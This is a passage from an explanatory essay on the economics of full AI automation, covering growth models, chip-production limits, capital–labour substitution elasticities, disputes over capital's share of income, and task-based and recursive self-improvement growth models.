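t = (1/g) ln(1 + gκ/f)

years. If g is 0.6 and κ is 3, an investment of 13 per cent of output gives 4.5 years. Cutting the investment to 0.1 per cent gives 12.5 years. A small start delays the outcome without changing it, so there is no state threshold here.

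Each of these periods starts on the day machines can do all the work, and the study can't be used to predict when, or whether, that day will come. Growth would be slower if some tasks still needed people or if investors took time to move their money. Binder presents the rates as what physical production would allow, and argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum added that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

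### Who would buy the output?

A common objection is that production cannot grow faster than demand. If people lose their wages, or have enough cars, firms will have no customers for output that doubles every year.

In von Neumann's economy, the customers are other producers. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) studies a version of the model that alternates between production and trade. On each market day, every producer sells its whole output and spends all the proceeds on inputs for the next period. Total spending therefore equals total revenue at any set of prices, a result known as Walras' law. Demand for a good may still be too high or too low, but Peskin proves that some set of prices leaves no good in short supply. Any good still in surplus at those prices has a price of zero.

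In the two-good economy, 1,000 machines, 667 in the workshop and 333 in the mine, produce 400 new machines and 4,000 tonnes of materials in a year. The workshop buys all 4,000 tonnes and pays with 133 new machines, so a tonne costs a thirtieth of a machine. The mine installs those 133 machines and the workshop installs the other 267. Of the 400 new machines, 100 replace worn-out ones and 300 add to the stock. Both businesses earn 30 per cent after wear, and everything sells even though households buy nothing.

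This answers the claim that sales to consumers must limit growth, but the model assumes that owners would choose to reinvest and doesn't show it. If the mine's owners kept their income as cash, the workshop would have unsold machines. If they spent it on houses, there would still be buyers, but growth would be slower. Binder argues that rivalry would keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, after two years the one that reinvested everything would produce about twice as much as the one that reinvested half.

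The objection is stronger in an economy that still makes mostly consumer goods. Sofa factories cannot switch immediately to making machine tools, and households that lose their wages may stop buying sofas before investors have ordered anything else. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, suggests keeping demand up by giving people a stake in capital through a public investment fund, as Alaska does. Such a fund would support sales of consumer goods, but any dividends people spent could not go toward building more machines.

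### The dispute over chips

AI chips may be the hardest part of the supply chain to expand. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the head of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC says customers have secured their electricity supply and now regard TSMC's chips as the bottleneck. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) finds that a shortage of skilled people will limit the growth of chip manufacturing over the decade to 2034, though it still considers a significant expansion plausible. Full automation would remove the limit set by this labor shortage.

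Some limits on growth are physical. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States considers AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed. Even with capable humanoid robots as well, the engineer expects advanced chip capacity to grow by only 17 or 18 per cent a year over the next two to three years, up from 14 per cent.

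A leading-edge chip plant takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, and the wait for them is 12 to 18 months. A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps. Nobody can fully simulate how those steps interact, so engineers have to run real wafers to find the faults. The plants are already largely automated apart from repairs, so robots would add little. The engineer says the growth figure is ultimately a guess.

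With fixed production methods, one slow input can hold back everything else. If chip output could never grow by more than 18 per cent a year, every industry that needed chips in fixed proportion to its output would eventually grow at that rate too, doubling about every four years. Binder doubts that chips would have this effect, because they are a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs and a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. In the third part of the series, including a separate start-up delay for chip plants and 90 days to process a wafer hardly changes the overall growth rate.

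Part of the disagreement is about timing. The engineer's forecast covers two to three years, about as long as it takes to build one plant, whereas Binder's rate applies after every supplier, including the makers of lithography machines, has had time to expand. But Binder's data are weak here because they use the average capital requirement of a broader industry group for chip plants, which are among the most expensive factories in the world. Binder acknowledges that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck.

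How much computing each job needs may matter more than either of these points. If an eight-chip server did the work of 130 people, replacing a US workforce of about 160 million would take roughly ten million chips, but it would take about a billion at the upper end of Carlsmith's range.

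## How easily capital must replace labour

Binder's growth rates are for an economy in which nobody works. Growth could also come to depend on capital alone while people still worked, if machines could replace them easily enough. Solow's 1956 example, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 2, allowed this because returns to capital never fell below a floor. Repeating the calculation for other values of σ shows how easily capital must replace labour for this to happen.

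### The elasticity threshold

Growth models usually assume that σ stays the same however much capital there is. Economists call production functions with this property CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. The normalised version is

Y/Y₀ = [π(K/K₀)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − π)(L/L₀)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₀, K₀ and L₀ are output, capital and labour at a chosen starting date, and π is capital's share of income on that date. Economies with different values of σ all start from the same point, so any later difference between them comes from σ. Klump and Preissler (2000), in *CES Production Functions and Economic Growth*, warn that some commonly used versions of the CES function are inconsistently specified, and find that a higher σ raises the steady state and makes permanent growth more likely.

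Now keep the workforce at L₀, let capital grow, and divide by capital:

Y/K = (Y₀/K₀)·[π + (1 − π)(K₀/K)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is above one, the second term in the brackets shrinks to nothing as K grows, and output per unit of capital falls only as far as

(Y₀/K₀)·π^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is one or less, there is no floor and the ratio falls to zero. The floor does the job that A did in the linear model. Without technical progress, growth continues only if

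s·(Y₀/K₀)·π^(σ/(σ−1)) > δ

Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output, so that Y₀/K₀ is 1/3, with π = 0.4 and δ = 5 per cent. Even if machines and people were perfect substitutes, the floor would be 0.4/3, or about 0.133. At that floor, an economy that saves 25 per cent of its output adds 3.3 per cent to its capital each year before depreciation. This is less than the 5 per cent it loses, so no elasticity is high enough. The same is true at any saving rate below 37.5 per cent. If the economy saves 50 per cent, the floor has to exceed 0.1, which requires σ above about 4.2.

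In this setting, σ above one is necessary but not sufficient for permanent growth. With σ = 2, the capital stock of the economy that saves 25 per cent settles at about 2.6 times its starting level, and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 52 per cent. With perfect substitution, the share would level off at 67 per cent.

Crossing the threshold also makes little immediate difference. At a saving rate of 50 per cent, capital initially grows by 11.7 per cent a year whatever σ is. Growth then slows, eventually stopping if σ = 4 but falling only to 0.3 per cent a year if σ = 5, a rate that doubles capital every 230 years.

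Automation can move the threshold by raising π, the share of income that capital earns for given amounts of capital and labour. The table shows the elasticity required at each value of π, holding Y₀/K₀ and δ constant.

| Capital's initial share, π | σ required if saving is 25% | σ required if saving is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none is enough | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | none is enough | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | none is enough | 1.7 |
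| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Automation that also raised output per unit of capital would lower these figures further. But capital's share can rise without the threshold getting closer. When σ is above one, accumulation alone raises the share, while output per unit of capital falls by exactly enough to leave the floor unchanged.

Technical progress that makes workers more effective makes it harder for capital to add to permanent growth, because capital then has to outgrow an effective workforce that is itself growing. De La Grandville's *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow* shows that above a threshold value of σ, income per person permanently grows faster than this kind of progress, at a rate that depends on saving. In the example, with 50 per cent saving and perfect substitution, capital alone could produce growth of only 1.7 per cent a year, so an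 economy whose workers already became 2 per cent more effective each year would gain no permanent growth from capital.

### Growth, wages and scarce resources

Trammell and Korinek's review reaches a more dramatic conclusion, that once σ rises above one throughout production, growth accelerates sharply and the labour share falls towards zero under almost any standard assumptions. They allow an exception for very low saving or very unproductive machines, which covers the economy that saves 25 per cent. But they expect technology to keep improving machines, which would raise the floor. If machines in that economy were perfect substitutes for people and became 1 per cent more productive each year, the floor would pass the required level after about forty years, and growth would then keep speeding up.

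The effect on wages is less certain. With a CES production function and a fixed workforce, wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power 1/σ, unless technology also changes what workers can do. Suppose output grows a hundredfold and labour starts with 60 per cent of income. With σ = 2, wages rise tenfold and the labour share falls to 6 per cent. With σ = 5, wages rise to 2.5 times their initial level and the share falls to 1.5 per cent. Wages stay flat only if capital and labour are perfect substitutes.

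Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the existing workers' total pay rises, although those whose skills are closest to the newcomers' may lose. This result requires constant returns to scale and no inputs other than capital and labour.

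Better robots can still cut wages by drawing investment away from the equipment that workers use. In an example from the review, one sector runs on robots alone and another combines workers with equipment. Investors move money between the sectors until both earn the same return. If equipment receives a third of income in the second sector, and robots are already in use, making robots four times as efficient halves wages. Wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

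If other inputs are poor substitutes for natural resources, resources eventually stop growth, and their owners receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is far off, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. They concentrate on a milder case in which resources receive a fixed share of income.

In that case capital cannot sustain growth by itself, however high σ is, but the limit may be distant. If natural resources earn 5 per cent of income in the economy that saves 50 per cent, and machines substitute perfectly for people, capital stops growing only at about 800 times its starting level. With steady technical progress, growth never stops. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, an economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year when capital earns a third of income, and eventually by 20 per cent a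 year when machines have replaced labour and capital earns 95 per cent.

Workers do worse when resources are scarce, because each additional machine or worker has less land and ore to work with. If all technical progress goes into machines, wages rise only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below one divided by resources' share of income. This means σ must be below 20 if the share is 5 per cent, and below 5 if it is 20 per cent. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, wages fall towards zero.

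Automating research can speed up growth even if σ is not above one. Suppose machines replace researchers while production remains Cobb–Douglas. More output then funds more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive if a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by more than about two-thirds of a per cent, where two-thirds is labour's share in production. If σ in production is below one, the threshold rises to 1 per cent. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of a third and three-fifths of a per cent for the whole economy, so both fall short. The estimate for semiconductors is about 5 per cent, assuming that industry gained nothing from research elsewhere.

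### What the estimates show

Economists estimate σ by measuring how much firms change their capital per worker when wages change relative to the cost of capital. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. This is close to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1, which most central-bank models assume for convenience.

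They argue that this average is much too high. Less precise studies report larger elasticities, which suggests that small or negative results often go unpublished. If researchers published whatever they found, imprecise studies would miss the true value in both directions, and their average would match that of precise ones. Correcting for the unpublished results lowers the average to 0.5.

The estimate falls further because Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and studies that use information on firms' demand for capital as well as for labour. The result is 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose upper bound is 0.6. They acknowledge that judgements about best practice are subjective, but correcting for publication bias alone puts σ far below one.

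The gap between 0.9 and 0.3 makes a large difference to how far extra capital can raise output. When σ is below one, the ceiling on output for a fixed workforce is (1 − π)^(σ/(σ−1)) times its starting level. With π = 0.4 and σ = 0.9, that ceiling is 99 times the starting level. The preferred estimate of 0.3, taken literally, means that an infinite supply of today's kind of machines would raise output by only 24 per cent.

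Another review, by Knoblach and colleagues, covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, takes its central value from that range, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.61, and allows values from 0.17 to 0.83. These are all below 1, so labour remains a complement to capital in every version of the model.

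Indirect evidence also suggests that σ is below one. Among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. And if σ had been well above one for centuries, better technology should have kept raising the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use all three points in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay that started a public dispute about the future of capital's share.

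### The dispute over capital's share

The essay revisits *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated. Accumulation by the rich can widen income inequality only if σ is above one, because otherwise capital's share of income does not rise as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel think that Piketty was wrong about the past for this reason, but that AI and robotics will make his theory true.

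They expect capital's share of income to approach 100 per cent once labour is no longer a bottleneck. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to 0.75. They expect the income figure to rise even higher, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in houses, which are of little use to an automated economy. They conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

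Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100 per cent. Albrecht accepts that AI may make substitution easy. But savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year after depreciation, and accumulation stops if returns fall below that. Capital's share could then settle at 60 or 70 per cent. The economy that saves 25 per cent of its output illustrates his point. *Capital in the 22nd Century* does not consider this possibility.

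If savers respond to returns instead of saving a fixed fraction, the floor must exceed depreciation plus the return they require. In the example, with a required return of 3 per cent, the floor must be above 0.08 and σ above about 2.8. This is lower than the 4.2 needed in an economy that saves 50 per cent, but only because these savers would save more, at least 62.5 per cent of output at the threshold.

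Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes old machines obsolete. A chip might lose 30 per cent of its value in a year, mostly because better ones appear, so capital would have to earn 33 per cent a year for ever. This argument leaves out a benefit of the same progress. If computing power becomes 25 per cent cheaper each year, the owner of an old chip loses money, but a dollar of new saving buys a third more computing than it did the year before. As long as extra computing remains useful, its output per dollar rises until it is high enough to provide the required return. Binder's estimates suggest that a fully automated economy might earn that return anyway, since they imply returns of more than 50 per cent a year after ordinary wear, before any allowance for scarcer ore or construction delays.

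Albrecht is also wrong that perfect substitution makes labour worthless. In the linear model, each person still produces B, however many machines there are, and at a saving rate of 25 per cent workers in the example keep a third of all income. The labour share goes to zero only if capital grows without limit, which can also happen when σ is finite. In the CES model, the share goes to zero across a wide range of saving rates and elasticities, so this outcome is not the knife-edge Albrecht calls it. Only the Cobb–Douglas case, in which shares never move, requires one exact elasticity.

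The objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax on returns means that capital must earn 8 per cent before tax. People build fewer machines until it does, and workers with less equipment earn less. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but owners could still consume it. The effect on wages could matter for decades if the labour share fell slowly. The objection applies less well to the endpoint that Trammell and Patel describe, because under perfect substitution wages don't depend on the amount of capital, so the tax slows growth without lowering wages.

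According to Albrecht, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier also regards the Trammell–Patel scenario as a knife-edge. *And once they take our jobs, will we be able to find new ones?* quotes Krier on a closely related question. Krier expects AI to improve unevenly and to need products, organisations and robots built around it. As long as a person working with AI achieves even slightly more than AI alone, people keep a comparative advantage. Krier thinks this "cyborg" period ends only when people get in the way of the work, computing power is very abundant, other bottlenecks have disappeared and nobody wants human services.

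The post that quotes Krier agrees about the near term but argues that the period could end well before demand for human services reaches zero. Krier told its author that the period might last ten to twenty years. The post predicts that unemployment would rise during the second half, because AI would take over new kinds of work faster than people could retrain for them.

Krier's argument is mainly about whether people will have jobs, and it can be right even if labour's share of income collapses. In the calculation with σ = 5, everyone still works and earns 2.5 times as much as before, but labour receives only 1.5 per cent of income. A small gain from adding a person to an AI system is enough to justify a job, and the owners of a rapidly growing stock of machines can still earn far more.

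The economist Garett Jones made two arguments for the opposite outcome, in which capital's share goes to zero, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026). In the first, the economy exists for people, so capital and labour always remain complements. In the second, AI in effect copies free workers, and capital becomes so abundant that it has no price, like air. Marginal Revolution presents these as a thought experiment, not a forecast. The second argument has an obvious problem, because owners would stop replacing machines long before the machines earned nothing.

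But capital's share can shrink if people have enough of what machines make. Trammell gives an example in Forethought's essay on labour as a luxury. A person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K and L are now amounts of machine-made and human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each extra unit soon adds very little. With L fixed at 1, machine-made goods take 91 per cent of spending when K is 1, 48 per cent when K is 5, and about 1 per cent when K is 10. No constant σ can describe this economy, because substitution gets harder as machines multiply.

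Trammell expects the labour share to fall anyway, partly because other goods will stay scarce. Buyers may also never have enough machines for some uses, such as a war or a lawsuit, where each side needs more than the other. Human services also take up the customer's time, so even a free live concert may lose its audience if people could spend the evening on something much better.

*Dos Capital* accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but suggests that the division of wealth among people may be the wrong worry if highly capable machines multiply without limit. This leaves open whether machines will become such good substitutes for people, given that σ has long been low.

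### Whether old estimates apply to new machines

Trammell and Patel answer that past estimates of σ describe machines that needed people to run them. A firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry, but would gain a lot from one that drove itself. On this view, σ changes with what the available technology can do.

A model in Trammell and Korinek's review shows how old data could mislead. Robots that can do any job exist from the start, but firms buy only ordinary equipment while workers are cheaper than robots. During this period, production is Cobb–Douglas with σ equal to one. As capital accumulates, wages rise until robots become worth buying. From then on, an extra robot and an extra worker are perfect substitutes. If equipment earns a third of income, the switch comes when capital per worker reaches half the price of a robot that can replace one person, or $500,000 for a robot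 costing $1 million. An economist with perfect data from before the switch would measure σ correctly but could not use those data to predict the change.

The model also implies that automation doesn't require further advances in AI. If machines that can do all work are possible at some price, rising wages eventually make them profitable. But the model assumes such machines are possible, and estimating σ can't test that assumption.

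In a 2026 discussion hosted by Patel, Imas pointed out that the labour share has stayed around 60 per cent even though whole jobs have been automated since the Industrial Revolution. Trammell replied that, in one sense, nothing has been completely automated yet, because people still do some of the work further down every supply chain. If he is right, there is no historical record of how complete automation affects the labour share, so the share's long stability is weak evidence against Trammell and Patel's forecast and no evidence for it.

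The old estimates remain useful for the period before machines can do everything. In models that divide production into tasks, firms may automate most of the work but still need people for the rest, and the difficulty of replacing those last workers can hold back the whole economy. Values below one are therefore a reasonable starting point for that period, but a poor guide to its end. *GATE*'s upper limit of 0.83 is as much an assumption about future technology as a finding about the past.

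The same applies to the model in Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which separates AI capital from ordinary machinery. In this model, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds a threshold that Yango considers far higher than standard estimates support. This argument works for AI that resembles past automation, but the estimates may not hold for other kinds of AI.

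More detailed measurements would help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that an elasticity for the whole economy may reveal little about how AI replaces labour in a particular firm or industry. Some researchers now estimate σ separately for each occupation by linking machines to the jobs that use them. If σ rose above one in an occupation, cheaper machines would start to increase capital's share of spending on that work instead of reducing it. Demand matters as well, but Imas says economists lack data on how consumers respond to prices. Imas also says the main US database of what each job involves is of low quality and rarely updated.

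## How much of the work must be automated

Growth models with a single elasticity of substitution treat all human work as one input. Many newer models divide production into tasks, such as drafting a contract or lifting a patient. In these models, a machine that can do a task fully replaces a person at it, but one task is a poor substitute for another, since extra contracts don't help a patient who needs lifting. Here σ measures how easily the output of one task replaces the output of another, and economists usually set it below one. Growth depends on what share of tasks machines can do and how fast that share rises. Estimates of the share needed before growth changes qualitatively range from 13 per cent to almost all.

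### When labour stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task. Machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computing improves. Let β be the share of tasks below that level, and measure capital so that one unit does as much work as one person. With K machines and L workers, labour stops being scarce when

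β ≥ K/(K + L)

The right-hand side is the machines' share of a combined workforce of machines and people. With ten machines for every worker, people make up one eleventh of that workforce. If a fifth of all tasks still need people, labour is scarcer on those tasks than machine time is on the others, so firms pay a premium for workers. If only a twentieth need people, there are more workers than those tasks can use. The remaining workers do the same tasks as machines and earn what a machine earns.

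Below the threshold, output is

Y = A[β^(1/σ)·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − β)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

and above it, output is simply

Y = A(K + L)

This is the linear model again, so the economy behaves like an AK economy even though people still do some tasks. The threshold does not depend on σ, so even an economy whose tasks are very poor substitutes for each other can still reach a point where one more machine is worth as much as one more worker.

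One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten machines per worker and a σ of 0.2. With A and L set to 1, their formulas give the following results.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 10/11 or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

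Automation greatly raises wages until machines can do about 82 per cent of the work, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which limit total output. Wages then fall by 85 per cent as that share rises to about 91 per cent, where they reach the level they would be at with no machines. With only one machine per worker, this threshold would be 50 per cent.

The AK behaviour lasts only while automation keeps ahead of accumulation. As owners build more machines, K/(K + L) rises, and machines must be able to do a larger share of tasks. If machines in the example could never do more than 10/11 of tasks, labour would become scarce again as soon as anyone added a machine, and output could never exceed about 20, however many machines there were. With σ below one, any fixed share below 100 per cent puts a ceiling on output, so growth can continue without limit only if machines keep taking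 over the remaining tasks.

Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and saving. With the parameters they use for their simulations, including a σ of 0.5, capital and output eventually grow by 18 per cent a year if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough. Wages depend on what fraction of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year:

- At 1 per cent a year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year, much as they have over the past century.
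- At 9 per cent, wages grow by 18 per cent a year, which is the maximum.
- At 15 per cent, they grow by only 6 per cent.
- Above 18 per cent, they eventually fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

Korinek and Suh state that the labour share tends to one in the range from 9 to 18 per cent. This looks like a slip, because wages in that range grow more slowly than output, so the share must tend to zero.

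If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and wages fall to the machine's level, however much people save. In a simulation where machines reach the limit in five years, wages collapse after about three. Another simulation combines a burst of rapid automation with a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, but by about the ninth year enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again, and wages start to rise. If a fixed supply of minerals that receives a tenth of income is added, labour stops being scarce after 25 years even when machines take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, because the minerals hold back capital accumulation but not automation.

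The threshold is therefore a parameter value that an economy can cross in either direction, and it moves as capital accumulates. An economy can also pass several tipping points and still have only one possible long-run outcome. In a growth model by Gersbach and colleagues, the four tipping points are stages on the way to one steady state.

### Feedback through research

Machines that do research can raise A as well as β, which creates the loop between research and output described earlier.

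*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for when such loops make growth accelerate without outside help. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when the thing before it rises by 1 per cent. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. If there are several loops, their strengths add up, and growth accelerates when the total exceeds one. When several stocks, such as chips and data, build up together, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix replaces this total, but the idea is the same.

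Korinek and Suh's model of automated research is a simple case. It uses Cobb–Douglas production, where σ is one. Let γ be the share of research tasks that machines do, and let q be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The loop has three links:

1. Technology that is 1 per cent better eventually raises output by 1/(1 − β) per cent, which is more than 1 because the extra output also pays for more capital.
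2. Output that is 1 per cent higher buys 1 per cent more research machines, which raises research effort by γ per cent.
3. Research effort that is 1 per cent higher improves technology by q per cent.

Growth becomes explosive if γq/(1 − β) is greater than one. Here β includes ordinary machinery as well as AI, so it is about 0.4 in an economy where capital receives 40 per cent of income. The table uses the earlier estimates of q, the last of which is for semiconductors.

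| Return to research, q | Research share needed if β = 0.4 | Research share needed if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | impossible | 60% |
| 3/5 | just out of reach | 33% |
| 5 | 12% | 4% |

The last row would apply only if every technology responded to research as strongly as chips have. But it shows why the share of work that must be automated depends so much on which research is automated.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model a larger system of loops, in which AI also improves its own software and the chips it runs on. The model has three kinds of input: today's labour share, how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI automates in each. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, growth becomes explosive when that share reaches 13 per cent. At 8 per cent, the long-run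 growth rate only doubles. Most of the increase in growth comes just before the threshold, because each small gain in loop strength raises growth more as the total strength approaches one.

Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

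In this model, explosive growth ends in a singularity, where output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could reach that point, so the model must stop applying before then. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only just past the 13 per cent threshold might take many decades to approach the singularity. But *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), the paper behind the column, includes a simple simulation that reaches it within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

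Both results depend on the Cobb–Douglas assumption. When σ is one, tasks keep the same share of spending however cheap and abundant AI makes them. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by the same percentage throughout the process. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important.

### Whether the loops are strong enough yet

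Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop inside AI companies, where better AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both recently grown about threefold a year. Using past data on how scores rise with computing power, they calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

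Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

The best available estimate is that each one-point rise in the models' score makes engineers about 9 per cent more productive. The score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. On these numbers, the loop has a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

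The figure could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and research does not speed up as much as engineers do, because experiments also need chips. The figure could also be higher for the newest models, because 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI brings in money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the loops are getting stronger and could soon be strong enough for it to do so.

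Even a loop that passes the tipping point may later fall back below it. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would at most double. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stop, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also warn that AI could become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, including improving algorithms, while progressing more slowly on the abilities most of the economy needs.

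*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that the time needed to develop each new system eventually limits how fast self-improvement accelerates, and that the acceleration can end as research gets harder. In this model, improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of computing power. Simpler models combine the two in one number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, running more copies of an AI system cannot make up for the tasks it cannot do.

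### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) centre their model on the tasks that machines cannot do. They call tasks weak links because, when σ is below one, total output depends most on the tasks the economy performs worst.

They begin with an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share z of all costs, while the output of every other task stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

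(1/(1 − z))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. Work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third, assuming it receives half of all labour income. The table shows the effect of infinite productivity in each, and adds a case where machines take over 95 per cent of the economy.

| σ between tasks | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (a third) | Nearly everything (95%) |
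|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy less than 20 per cent larger. The bottom row shows the Cobb–Douglas case, which the 13 per cent result assumes. In that case, perfecting even the smallest task makes output infinite. The two papers' results differ so widely mainly because they use different values of σ.

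The cognitive-work figure is too low in one respect. It holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which in effect assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were just as productive there, the number of people in those jobs would double. With the same σ and the same amount of capital, the economy would then be about 48 per cent larger instead of 19 per cent. Retraining would be slow and incomplete, so the true figure is probably between the two, and neither is close to explosive growth.

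The case for weak links also draws on history. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their account, the main benefit of automation comes from moving work from people to these faster-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

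These numbers rest on estimates from ChatGPT. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, year by year. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

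Jones and Tonetti then let automation and research speed each other up, and consider three possible endings. If people must always do a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they set at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can do everything by some finite date, growth explodes. In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the result depends on the strength of the feedback. Call that strength R, and let the population grow at a rate n. As long as R is below one, income per person eventually grows at

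Rn/(1 − R)

If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in private business, R is 0.95, and with population growth of 1 per cent, long-run growth is 19 per cent a year. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, R is about 2 and growth explodes. The growth rate is extremely sensitive to R near one. An R of 0.90 would give 9 per cent a year instead of 19, and an R above one gives no steady rate, so it would take very good data to tell which side of the threshold an economy was on.

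Growth takes a strikingly long time to accelerate. In the private-business case, growth is only 2.5 per cent in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three endings look the same for the next 75 years. Even in the computer-industry case, income does not become infinite until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the delay occurs because machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth can accelerate much. For instance, computers can already invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

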